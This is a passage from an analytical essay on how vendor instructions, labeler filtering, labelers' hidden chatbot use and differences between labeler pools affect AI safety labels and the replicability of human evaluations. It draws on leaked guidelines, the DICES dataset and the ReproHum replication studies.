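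The title also includes the word "Updated," and according to the introduction for labelers, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. If a research group tested one model under the old rules and its successor under the new ones, the successor would probably look safer even if both behaved identically. The group could use the labels' dates to detect this only if it knew when the rules had changed.

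The introduction also warned labelers that if they marked an answer as unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This advice pushes doubtful cases toward "safe", whereas Redwood's training rule pushed them toward "injury". It also makes it less clear whose judgment a label reflects. In Coyne's terms, labelers who apply written rules are extending somebody else's judgment, but Surge AI invited them to check their reading of the rules against their own opinions.

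Labelers also had to mark claims about AI taking over the world, a subject many AI safety researchers study, as "Unrelated to Safety". A researcher who used these labels to estimate how often a chatbot made such threatening claims could get a rate of zero, however often it had made them.

Surge AI told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were intentionally provocative. The document was last updated only a year before Inc.'s article, though Surge AI may have been referring to the first version. Its introduction is written for people who mark chatbot answers, which suggests that labelers used the document. But Surge AI could have kept the resulting labels for its own research, and Inc. doesn't connect the rules to any particular client's data.

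### A client that didn't know the instructions

A second Surge AI leak involves a named client, Anthropic. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a spreadsheet of websites that Surge AI's workers could or couldn't use when improving Anthropic's models. Approved sites included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and prohibited ones included *The New York Times* and Reddit. Part of the project was to make the AI cite documents more accurately.

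Anthropic said a vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had been "unaware of its existence until today". Surge AI declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic's account is right, the company could have published every instruction it gave Surge AI and still left out this list. The list could have affected the data. If labelers also used it to check facts, they might have marked a true claim as unsupported because the best evidence for it was in *The New York Times*.

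Instructions can also change who judges a question. GlobalLogic, another company that rates answers for Google, used to tell raters to "please skip this task" if they lacked the necessary expertise. According to Android Authority, which cites TechCrunch, new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that require specialized knowledge.

Suppose a fifth of the labelers know enough chemistry to judge answers about poisons, and that they are right 90% of the time while everyone else is right 60% of the time. Under the old rule, if everyone follows it, only the labelers who know chemistry judge these answers, so 90% of the labels are correct. Under the new rule, if the work is spread evenly, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%, are correct. The labeler pool is the same in both cases, so even a perfect description of it in a paper would not explain the difference.

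### Removing cheats and removing dissenters

Vendors have to filter their contractors' work. If Scale AI had delivered everything its contractors wrote for Bulba Experts, Google would have paid for gibberish. But a filter that removes people for disagreeing can also remove honest contractors who hold a minority view.

Suppose ten labelers each judge the same 100 chatbot answers, and seven of them mark the same ten answers as harmful. The other three might be cheats who click at random and mark about half of the answers as harmful. Or they might be careful people with a stricter idea of harm, who mark the same ten answers plus 20 others that explain how burglars or stalkers operate. Either way, the vendor removes them for disagreeing with the majority.

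| | Three cheats | Three dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two labelers, before filtering | 73% | 91% |
| Share of all labels that are "harmful", before filtering | 22% | 16% |
| Average agreement, after filtering | 100% | 100% |
| Share of labels that are "harmful", after filtering | 10% | 10% |

The client receives the same file whether the three labelers were cheating or sincerely disagreed. If they were cheating, filtering has corrected an inflated rate of harm. If they sincerely disagreed, it has hidden the fact that 30% of the labelers objected to another 20 answers. The perfect agreement would then be misleading, because the vendor produced it by removing them.

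The two cases are easy to tell apart before filtering, because the cheats agree with each other only about half the time, while the dissenters always agree with each other. A researcher would need the removed labels and a persistent identifier for each labeler to see this. Real cases are harder to tell apart, since dissenters also disagree among themselves and some cheats mark everything as safe. Showing labelers a few answers twice would still help, because a careful dissenter usually repeats their judgment and someone who clicks at random often doesn't.

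Filtering labelers with gold standard questions can also remove dissenters if the questions cover borderline cases. A labeler who is paying attention should spot an obvious death threat, but may still disagree with the answer key about whether a joke is hateful. To judge a vendor's filter, a client would therefore need to see the test questions as well as the pass rate.

Some published datasets disclose filtering that removes doubtful cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, reports discarding pairs of answers when a labeler couldn't determine which was better. Readers of that paper at least know that the remaining pairs are easier than the original ones.

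### Labelers who secretly use chatbots

Model-written work is harder to filter out than gibberish because it often looks better than honest work. Researchers who measured how common it is on marketplaces got very different results.

The best known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran a program that recognizes model-written text. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is an unusually tempting task to give a chatbot, since it can do it in seconds.

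In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave an ordinary survey about privacy and drones to about 50 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, another site where researchers recruit participants. The survey had multiple-choice and open questions. They suspected over 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a model for at least one open answer, but fewer than 10% of those on Prolific. Copying and pasting was among the main signs of model use. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate did little to guarantee honest work. The two Mechanical Turk studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't show how fast model use grew.

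The most direct evidence suggests that the problem on Prolific is small. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched the chats to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They found that 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but that it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions.

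The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have. The rate across all of Prolific could be lower, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users. These figures also measure something different from the earlier ones. A worker who consults a chatbot once in 500 tasks counts as a worker who uses AI, but only 0.2% of that worker's submissions are affected.

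Just 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Such concentration could matter for a dataset like WebGPT's, in which five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. If one of those five had relied on a chatbot, the chatbot could have written or chosen about a tenth of the dataset.

Payment decisions did little to discourage the practice. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and visible instructions prohibiting AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Safety labels are often answers of this kind, and a click on "harmful" looks the same whether a person chose it independently or followed a chatbot's recommendation.

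A filter based on agreement can also fail when labelers secretly use a model. Labelers who ask the same chatbot which of two answers is less harmful will usually agree with each other. If they are the majority, the filter removes people who judged the answers themselves. The resulting labels would be consistent, but they would reflect the chatbot's answers instead of people's judgment. Researchers who used these labels to evaluate the same chatbot would in effect be comparing it with itself.

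Detection programs also make errors, and the same detector can improve the data from one labeler pool and damage the data from another, depending on how many answers are model-written. According to Inc., supervisors on Bulba Experts were advised to use ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. A hypothetical detector might catch 80% of model-written answers and wrongly flag 10% of human ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are model-written, it flags 640 of those and only 20 human answers. If only ten are model-written, it flags eight of them and 99 human answers, so more than nine in ten of the removed answers are human-written.

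Researchers have acted on uncertain evidence of this kind. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen some written by models. Of those 44, 17 rejected the work and 17 blocked workers. Such decisions can rest on unreliable signals and lose valid data, according to the survey's report.

Keystroke records would be better evidence, and Xu and Malkin recommend collecting them. But close monitoring of labelers is contentious. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spied on its AI trainers.

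There are no comparable measurements for labeling vendors, though workers clearly do use AI to label data in commercial projects. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs for it. The project rules ban ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Firing a contractor prevents further violations by that person but doesn't correct the labels they already delivered. To find those labels, a client would have to know about the firing and have worker identifiers in the data.

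### Losing access to a labeler pool

Even with complete records, a research group may be unable or unwilling to hire the same people again. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Metz also cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop working with Scale.

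OpenAI said that Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it was already moving to vendors with more specialized expertise before Meta took its stake in Scale AI. But the deal also raised concerns that Meta could learn about its competitors' work, which makes some replications awkward. For example, OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's labelers through Scale AI. To recruit there again, it would have to show its prompts and model outputs to a company almost half owned by a competitor.

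A university group might not mind, and could still hire Scale AI. In April 2026, The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* quoted labelers in Britain, the United States and Australia who worked through Outlier, another Scale AI site. But the group would probably get different people from those OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, because Scale AI has since stopped serving some countries, banned many suspected cheats and recruited more people with doctorates and nursing degrees. Nurses may well judge medical answers differently from Scale AI's earlier contractors.

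Some of the original labelers may now work for other vendors, but a persistent identifier normally works only within one company's system, so someone who moved from Scale AI to Mercor would appear in a new dataset as a new person. Researchers attempting a replication could also find most of a team and still miss the people who mattered most, such as WebGPT's five busiest contractors.

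## How far labels and significance tests depend on who labeled

Losing access to a labeler pool matters for a replication only if other people would label differently. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measured this for a task outside AI safety. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and form to watch videos of faces and tick which of 30 emotions they saw, or "unsure". At most two people in each city labeled any one video. The released data covers 38,499 videos. Its almost four million labels come from about 127,000 completed forms, each counted as 31 labels, one per box.

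### Agreement within and between labeler pools

Wong and colleagues start from Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two labelers each mark 20 of 100 chatbot answers as harmful and disagree about 16 answers. If each had chosen 20 answers at random, they would have disagreed about 32 on average (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 100). Their agreement, corrected for chance, is therefore 1 − 16/32, or 0.5.

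Correcting agreement for chance makes the most difference when harm is rare. Two labelers who each mark 2 answers out of 100 as harmful, and disagree about 2, give the same label 98% of the time. But labeling at random at the same rates would match 96% of the time, so their corrected agreement is about 0.5. Redwood's labelers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and found injuries in 2.4%. If both labelers of each snippet said "Yes" about that often, their corrected agreement would be about 0.92, so their high agreement wasn't just a result of injuries being rare.

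To compare two pools, Wong and colleagues use the same formula but pair each labeler only with labelers from the other pool. They call the result cross-replication reliability. A score of 1 means that labelers in different pools always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Labelers can agree perfectly within each of two pools and still have a chance-corrected agreement of 0 across pools. Suppose everyone in pool A marks the same 20 of 100 answers as harmful, and everyone in pool B agrees on another set of 20, with only four answers in both sets. Labelers from different pools then disagree about 32 answers, exactly as many as expected by chance. If two research groups each bought labels from a different pool, both would report perfect agreement and a harm rate of 20%, so their studies would seem to confirm each other.

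"Contentment" showed a similar pattern. Agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is zero apart from estimation error. For "sadness", by contrast, agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between the two, so labelers in different cities agreed almost as much as labelers in the same city.

| Label | Within Mexico City | Within Budapest | Within Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | Budapest and Kuala Lumpur |
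|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Unsure | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement on all 31 labels. Someone who chose a pool by that measure would have picked it even for contentment, where the other two cities resembled each other but not Kuala Lumpur. The "unsure" row suggests that pools can differ about which cases are doubtful, so a group that restored Redwood's missing answer option with new labelers might not find the snippets that Redwood's labelers would have marked.

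Low agreement between two pools can mean that they judge differently, or just that the labels within each pool are noisy. For awe, the 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest looks terrible until one sees that agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalized score:

normalized agreement = agreement between pools / √(agreement within pool A × agreement within pool B)

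The score is roughly the correlation between two pools' average answers for each video, after removing the effect of noise within the pools. A perfect replication would therefore score 1, however much the labelers within each pool disagreed. For Mexico City and Budapest, the score is 0.69 for awe and 0.91 for sadness. For Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, it is −0.06 for contentment. The score becomes unreliable when agreement within a pool is close to zero. For shame, where agreement within Mexico City was 0.02, the formula gives 2.15 for Mexico City and Budapest, which is impossible for a correlation.

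Wong and colleagues attribute the differences to the labelers, reasoning that the videos, platform and form were the same. But the videos overlapped only in part. No city's labelers covered more than 27,666 of the 38,499, so some of the gaps in agreement within cities could come from the videos. Differences in the videos are unlikely to explain the result for contentment, since the observed disagreement between two cities counts only videos labeled in both. The release calls the labelers of every video "Rater 1" and "Rater 2", placeholders that don't identify anyone, so it can't be used to check whether a few people who labeled many videos produced the pattern in Kuala Lumpur.

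Recognizing an emotion is a different task from judging harm, so these figures can't be applied to safety labels. But they are a counterexample to the argument that, because labelers in an unnamed pool agreed with each other, another pool would have agreed with them.

A client can test how much its labels depend on who labeled without learning who the labelers were. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted people, such as the researchers themselves, relabel a random sample, with at least two people per item. The client can then calculate agreement within each group and between the two groups. Wong and colleagues warn that if the purchased labels agree with each other much more closely than the trusted ones do, the vendor's labelers may have colluded or worked from oversimplified instructions. Labelers who all secretly asked the same chatbot could produce the same pattern.

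### Repeating the same task

A result can replicate even when labelers often disagree. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) examined nine datasets whose labels researchers had collected several times, usually three to five. For five of them, Mechanical Turk workers watched short news videos and picked the relevant concepts from a list. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25 to 0.44, but the share of workers who picked each concept hardly changed from one round to the next, with correlations of about 0.85 or higher. Workers also agreed about as much with workers in other rounds as with those in their own. They evidently disagreed because the task was subjective, and 15 workers per video were enough for a stable average.

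This is a reason not to dismiss data like Anthropic's harmlessness labels just because agreement is low. But a stable average needs several labels per item, and a single label from one of those workers would have poorly predicted the next worker's label.

The same people could take part in more than one round of the video task, which may have made its results look more repeatable than they were. In two other tasks, sorting product reviews and sorting tweets about disasters, nobody could take part twice, and the majority answers still didn't differ significantly between any two of the five weekly rounds. However, each task used only 20 texts, and every round recruited from Mechanical Turk, so the new workers came from much the same pool.

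Inel and colleagues measured repeatability in two ways, and only the facial expression videos scored low on both. These videos were also the only data whose labelers came from substantially different populations. In a fourth round, with international labelers, overall agreement was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities. A vendor that judged its pools by agreement would rank this mixed pool last, though its members may simply have read faces in more varied ways. Inel and colleagues recommend recruiting several pools, each made up of people with similar backgrounds, and comparing them.

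Labels can also change because time has passed. In the ninth dataset, people rated how closely two words are related, first around 2001 and then in two rounds nearly 20 years later. The two later rounds correlated at 0.95 with each other, but at only 0.84 and 0.87 with the first. The later labelers rated "Maradona" and "football" as much less closely related than the first group had, and did the same for "Arafat" and "peace", though nobody had made a mistake. A group that repeats a safety study after many years could get a different result for the same reason, even if it uses the original instructions and vendor.

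### Safety judgments in DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how labelers differ in rating safety data. They recruited 123 people in the United States, who each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The form had 16 safety questions on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". A single "Yes" made that person's overall rating of the conversation "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

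Google's in-house safety experts labeled the conversations too, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Replacing the crowd with the experts would therefore raise the chatbot's measured rate of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points for the same conversations. The gap could be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose a sample with many provocative conversations.

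Agreement within each racial or ethnic group also varied, though the ranking depends on the measure. White labelers were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular answer, and multiracial labelers were the least likely. Latine labelers agreed most when agreement was corrected for chance. The two measures can differ because labelers in a group that calls nearly everything safe will often give the same answer, but mostly by chance. Each group was small, with 25 white and 22 Latine labelers after filtering, so a few unusual people could have affected the ranking.

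*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of DICES, finds that race, gender and age interact in how people judge safety, and that their effects also depend on how harmful the conversation is. For example, the difference between men and women may vary by age group. If a paper reports only the percentage of women and the percentage of people under 35, readers can't tell how many raters were women under 35, which they would need to know to recruit a similar pool.

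*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations that different groups of labelers judged differently. In one, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. Labelers with a college education called that unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. The researchers found these examples by searching for differences between groups, so the examples don't show how often the groups disagree.

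Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 labelers, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. The second group may have been careless, or may sincerely have seen nothing wrong with any of the conversations. Readers can examine the evidence because the released files still contain the removed labelers' answers and the time they took.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which presents a dataset of safety labels for generated images, describes a filter with a more obvious effect on the results. The researchers flagged labelers who chose "Not harmful" very often, because someone who always gives that answer can pass attention checks whose correct answer is "Not at all harmful". They then reviewed the flagged labelers' work by hand and could keep those who had written thoughtful comments. Removing everyone flagged would have excluded tolerant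 labelers and made the images look more harmful.

The labelers in DICES seem to have come through vendors. Their consent form says that the anonymous rater codes were "provided by the vendors", without naming any. Google linked each code to the person's demographic answers, labels and working times, and published the linked data. A client can therefore get persistent labeler identifiers from a vendor and share them with other researchers.

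### Significance tests that ignore who labeled

These identifiers also affect how much confidence readers can place in a comparison between two models. Researchers usually express that confidence as a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

Many calculations treat each item's labels as independent of every other item's. Suppose one strict labeler rates 125 conversations. That person's strictness pushes all 125 ratings in the same direction, and a replication with a different labeler could push them the other way. A calculation that treats the ratings as if they came from 125 different people wrongly assumes that differences in strictness will roughly cancel out.

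Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. Their method, bootstrapping, creates new datasets by drawing at random from an existing one. Anything drawn goes back into the pool, so some conversations and labelers appear several times in a new dataset and others not at all.

The researchers draw a sample of conversations and labelers and use the labelers' answers as the human reference. They then draw labelers again for the same conversations and treat the new answers as if they came from model A. They produce model B's answers in the same way but change a fixed fraction of them at random, so B is worse than A by design. Each model's accuracy is the share of conversations in which its most common answer matches the most common answer in the reference.

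They repeat this 1,000 times and record how far A beats B each time. To see what chance alone would produce, they also randomly mix A's and B's answers and measure the difference again. The p-value is the proportion of differences from the mixed data that exceed the differences between the real A and B.

The researchers ran the DICES simulation in two ways. In the tracked version, they drew one set of labelers and used them for every conversation, so a strict labeler stayed strict throughout. In the untracked version, they drew new labelers for each conversation. Only the untracked version is possible without persistent labeler identifiers.

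They also used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had labeled for toxicity. The same people labeled all 20 comments in a batch, so the tracked version draws batches first, then comments and labelers within them. The table gives the smallest number of labels at which the accuracy test was significant.

| Dataset | Share of model B's answers changed | Labelers tracked | Labelers not tracked |
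|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30% | 5,000 labels (p = 0.045) | 5,000 labels (p = 0.019) |
| DICES | 20% | Not significant even with 50,000 | 25,000 labels (p = 0.017) |
| Toxicity | 30% | 2,500 labels (p = 0.009) | 500 labels (p = 0.035) |
| Toxicity | 20% | 5,000 labels (p = 0.019) | 1,000 labels (p = 0.038) |

In the first row, both p-values are below 0.05, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion whether or not the labelers were tracked, but would be too confident in it if they weren't. But in the second row, a group with 25,000 labels and no labeler identifiers would report a significant difference that a group able to track its labelers would not find even with twice as many labels.

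On the toxicity data, tracking the labelers raises the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tested only certain totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the test could have become significant anywhere between 250 and 500 labels without tracking and anywhere between 1,000 and 2,500 with it. The true increase could therefore be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

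The models in these simulations were people's answers with random changes, and actual chatbots' mistakes are less random. Model B was always worse, so the untracked tests that found a difference were right. The simulations don't measure how often such tests would find a difference between two equally good models, though p-values that are too small should make this more common. Pandita and colleagues describe DICES as having 123 labelers, so they apparently kept the 19 people its creators removed.

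Collecting answers from more people can reduce the problem, because with the usual three to five labels per item, the result depends heavily on who gave them. Comparing the full spread of answers instead of the most common one also helps. If 51% of people call one reply unsafe and 95% call another unsafe, the most common answer is "unsafe" for both, which hides the difference. On DICES, a test that used the spread of answers needed only 1,000 labels with tracking, compared with 5,000 for a test that used accuracy. But those 1,000 labels came from 100 labelers per conversation, so they covered only ten conversations, far too few to represent what a chatbot does in use.

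None of this is possible without identifiers. Pandita and colleagues name the shortage of suitable datasets as their main constraint. Of Anthropic's two releases, for example, only the red-teaming conversations clearly include an identifier for each person. When a vendor delivers labels without identifiers, the client can still calculate a p-value but cannot tell how much too small it is.

### Inferring lost instructions from labels

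Labels might also help recover instructions that a vendor withheld or a research group lost. If labelers marked every answer about weapons as unsafe and every answer about drugs as safe, one could guess at the rule. Oesterling and colleagues used this idea to develop a method that builds a small, readable model of each labeler.

The researchers first had a language model, GPT-4o, list the safety-related words and phrases in a large set of texts. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". One program marks which concepts appear in each text, and another looks for simple combinations that predict when a particular labeler will answer "unsafe". This gives the researchers a short list of rules for each labeler, and they can compare the lists.

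One test of the method used labels produced under known instructions. GPT-4o labeled texts once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered the difference from the labels alone. Its rules for the first set of labels relied on drugs, and its rules for the second relied on weapons.

This was an easy test, because the two instructions differed by a whole topic. The rules in Surge AI's leaked guidance often depend on finer distinctions, such as whether an explanation of a crime is "high-level". A list of a text's concepts shows that the text mentions burglary but not how much detail it gives, so the method could easily miss such a rule.

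On DICES, the researchers applied the method to human labelers, using a new list of concepts that also described what the user and the chatbot were doing. They compared each labeler's rules with rules derived from the expert labels. The task was to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some labelers marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

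Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as gaps in the instructions. They could make this distinction only because they knew what the task was. Someone with only the labels might have concluded that the instructions told people to judge the whole conversation.

The labelers may not have been at fault, either. The screenshot that Aroyo and colleagues published highlights the last reply, but they describe several questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harm, bias or misinformation. A labeler who read the questions that way could reasonably have counted what the user said. This explanation, too, requires having the instructions as well as the labels.

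The method also needs many labels from each person. Every DICES labeler rated 350 conversations, but many labelers in a larger project may rate only a few dozen. If a vendor delivers one merged label per answer, the method can produce only one set of rules for the whole pool. Two groups with opposite rules could then look like a single inconsistent labeler.

Rules inferred for human labelers are also harder to check than rules inferred for AI models. When the labelers were AI models, the researchers removed the concepts that seemed to have triggered an "unsafe" label and asked the same model again. The model usually responded to the edited text as the inferred rules predicted. To run this check on people, a group would have to find the original labelers again.

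Even so, the method could help with narrow questions, such as the one the Sama labeler asked OpenAI about sexual violence, which has no recorded answer. If OpenAI kept the labels and they cover enough similar stories, the method might show which rule the team followed, but not whether OpenAI told them to follow it.

### Comparing vendors on the same task

None of these studies compares one labeling vendor with another. No published study seems to have had several vendors judge the same chatbot answers for harm. The DOC experiments came closest. They found a gap between Mechanical Turk and Surge AI, but in a preliminary test of a question about authorship. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) describes two vendors labeling the same texts, but the texts were product reviews.

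The largest direct comparison, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), had four labeling companies and Mechanical Turk workers outline surgical instruments in the same video frames, using the same instructions. The companies didn't know they were in a study. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work, while the companies delivered none. Each company's share of images without severe errors was more than twice Mechanical Turk's, at between a quarter and four fifths of the cost.

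At all four labeling companies in the study, a senior worker reviews each outline and can change it before delivery. The client normally receives only the corrected version, but Rädsch and colleagues obtained both versions through a software company that handles such projects. The review made little difference. When the reviewers had detailed instructions, the median quality score didn't change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two.

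Better instructions helped much more. The shortest instructions had 168 words, and the longest had 961 words plus pictures. Labelers given the longest instructions did far better than those given the shortest, even when a reviewer had corrected the second group's work.

The effect of instructions also depends on who reads them. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), adding pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by 34% at the labeling companies and by 14% on Mechanical Turk, comparing medians. Researchers who repeat a study with the original instructions but a different pool of labelers may therefore lose some of the benefit of those instructions.

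These results apply only partly to safety labels. Researchers can measure how far an outline is from the edge of an instrument in a photograph, but they have no similar way to check a vendor's labels for how harmful a joke is. The finding about internal review probably doesn't apply at all, because correcting an outline is very different from removing a labeler who disagrees with the majority. The finding about instructions is more likely to apply, since labelers need even more guidance when they can't see the right answer.

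A similar study of harm would be fairly simple to design. A research group could send the same few hundred chatbot answers and the same instructions to several vendors, ask each for persistent labeler identifiers and unfiltered labels, and calculate agreement within and between vendors. The group might not be able to name the vendors, however. Confidentiality agreements prevented Rädsch and colleagues from naming their four companies, so nobody else can repeat the experiment with the same four.

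## Attempts to repeat published human evaluations, and what papers leave out

Confidentiality agreements prevent others from repeating the comparison of labeling companies, but most published human evaluations are hard to repeat even when no vendor took part. The best evidence comes from ReproHum, a UK-funded project in which research groups from several countries tried to replicate human evaluations of language software, such as programs that translate or summarize text. The groups wanted to learn which features of an evaluation, such as the number of labelers, make its results easier to replicate.

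### Finding studies to repeat

For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched two leading outlets, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the journal TACL, for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 papers and excluded 61, for example because a paper only discussed human evaluation, or because repeating its evaluation would have required specialists such as doctors or more than $2,000 in payments to labelers.

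Of the remaining 116 papers, 59 didn't make clear how many people did the labeling, and 37 didn't make clear what kind of people they were. Most of the papers that did say what kind had used crowdworkers, usually from Mechanical Turk. Fewer than 5% of the 116 gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

Belz and colleagues therefore wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers to ask for the outputs that the labelers had judged, the form the labelers had filled in, the number and type of labelers, and the total cost.

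| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All required details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

The last 15 papers are 13% of the suitable ones, and most took several rounds of questions. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), estimates more broadly that other researchers could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help.

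By asking, Belz and colleagues also found that some papers had misleadingly described their labelers as experts. The authors explained that these were graduate students or colleagues. Calling them experts gives readers about as little information as the DOC paper's description of Surge AI's labelers as "highly skilled and educated native speakers."

### Why the details were missing

The most common obstacle was getting no reply from authors, which happened with 71 papers even after reminders. Some of those authors may still have had everything a replication needed.

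When authors replied but couldn't help, it was usually because they had since left their university position and nobody had kept the files. Other details may never have been written down. In one experiment, researchers had excluded labelers who failed improvised attention checks but could no longer say exactly what the checks were.

Sometimes the details existed, but some authors in commercial research groups couldn't share them for business reasons. The original labelers can also be unavailable. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool.

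A labeling vendor adds another party that can withhold details, as Redwood found when it couldn't report its labelers' pay. But a vendor might also keep better records than a graduate student. Its database of tasks, dates and worker codes could outlast a folder on a laptop, provided the company survives and the contract lets the client use the database.

The fourth obstacle was errors in the original studies. Belz and colleagues picked six experiments to replicate and found flaws in five. They don't name the papers, but they list the kinds of flaw:

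- Mistakes in the published figures made some systems look better or worse than they were.
- Researchers had meant to show items in random order but hadn't.
- A paper reported that all labelers did equal amounts of work, though the files showed very different amounts.
- When labelers disagreed, researchers had used the answer of a preferred labeler instead of an average.
- Researchers had barred people who failed an attention check from further work but kept the labels those people had already delivered.
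- The number of items in a paper didn't match the files.

Belz and colleagues could find these errors because the original authors had shared their files. If a vendor sets the order of the items or merges the labels, a client who receives only the final labels probably can't find such mistakes.

The flaws also forced the project to change its plan. Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would produce a result that meant little, but a corrected experiment would no longer be a repeat of the original. The project decided to standardize and correct the experiments first, then have two groups run each one and compare the two new results. It also gave up trying to match every detail. When nobody knew how the original researchers had done something, both groups used a sensible solution that the project had agreed on.

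### New labelers for the same German translations

A replication can produce a different result even when the original authors help and their materials are complete. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated an evaluation of a program that checks English-to-German translations for mistakes. It highlights English words whose meaning the translation seems to omit and German words it seems to add. In the original study, by Vamvas and Sennrich, two labelers each reviewed about 700 highlighted passages, deciding whether the translation was wrong at that point and choosing a reason from a list.

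Plátek and colleagues used the same translations, two-page instructions and on-screen form as the original study. The form ran on a modified version of a free labeling program, and some of the software it needed was no longer available. The replication was possible only because the original authors had saved a complete working copy. Plátek and colleagues also found that the script that calculated the results kept only the last highlighted passage when a sentence contained several. Correcting this bug restored fewer than 4% of the examples and changed the results little.

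The biggest difference was the labelers. The original study used Swiss German speakers in Zurich who worked on language technology. The new labelers were students recruited through universities in Bielefeld and Munich, and one of them studied public health because the researchers couldn't find a second interested student from the original field. All four were native German speakers.

| Share of highlighted passages | Original | Replication |
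|---|---|---|
| Suspected omissions that were real omissions | 36.3% | 14.2% |
| Suspected omissions with any translation error | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Suspected additions that were real additions | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Suspected additions with any translation error | 7.4% | 6.8% |

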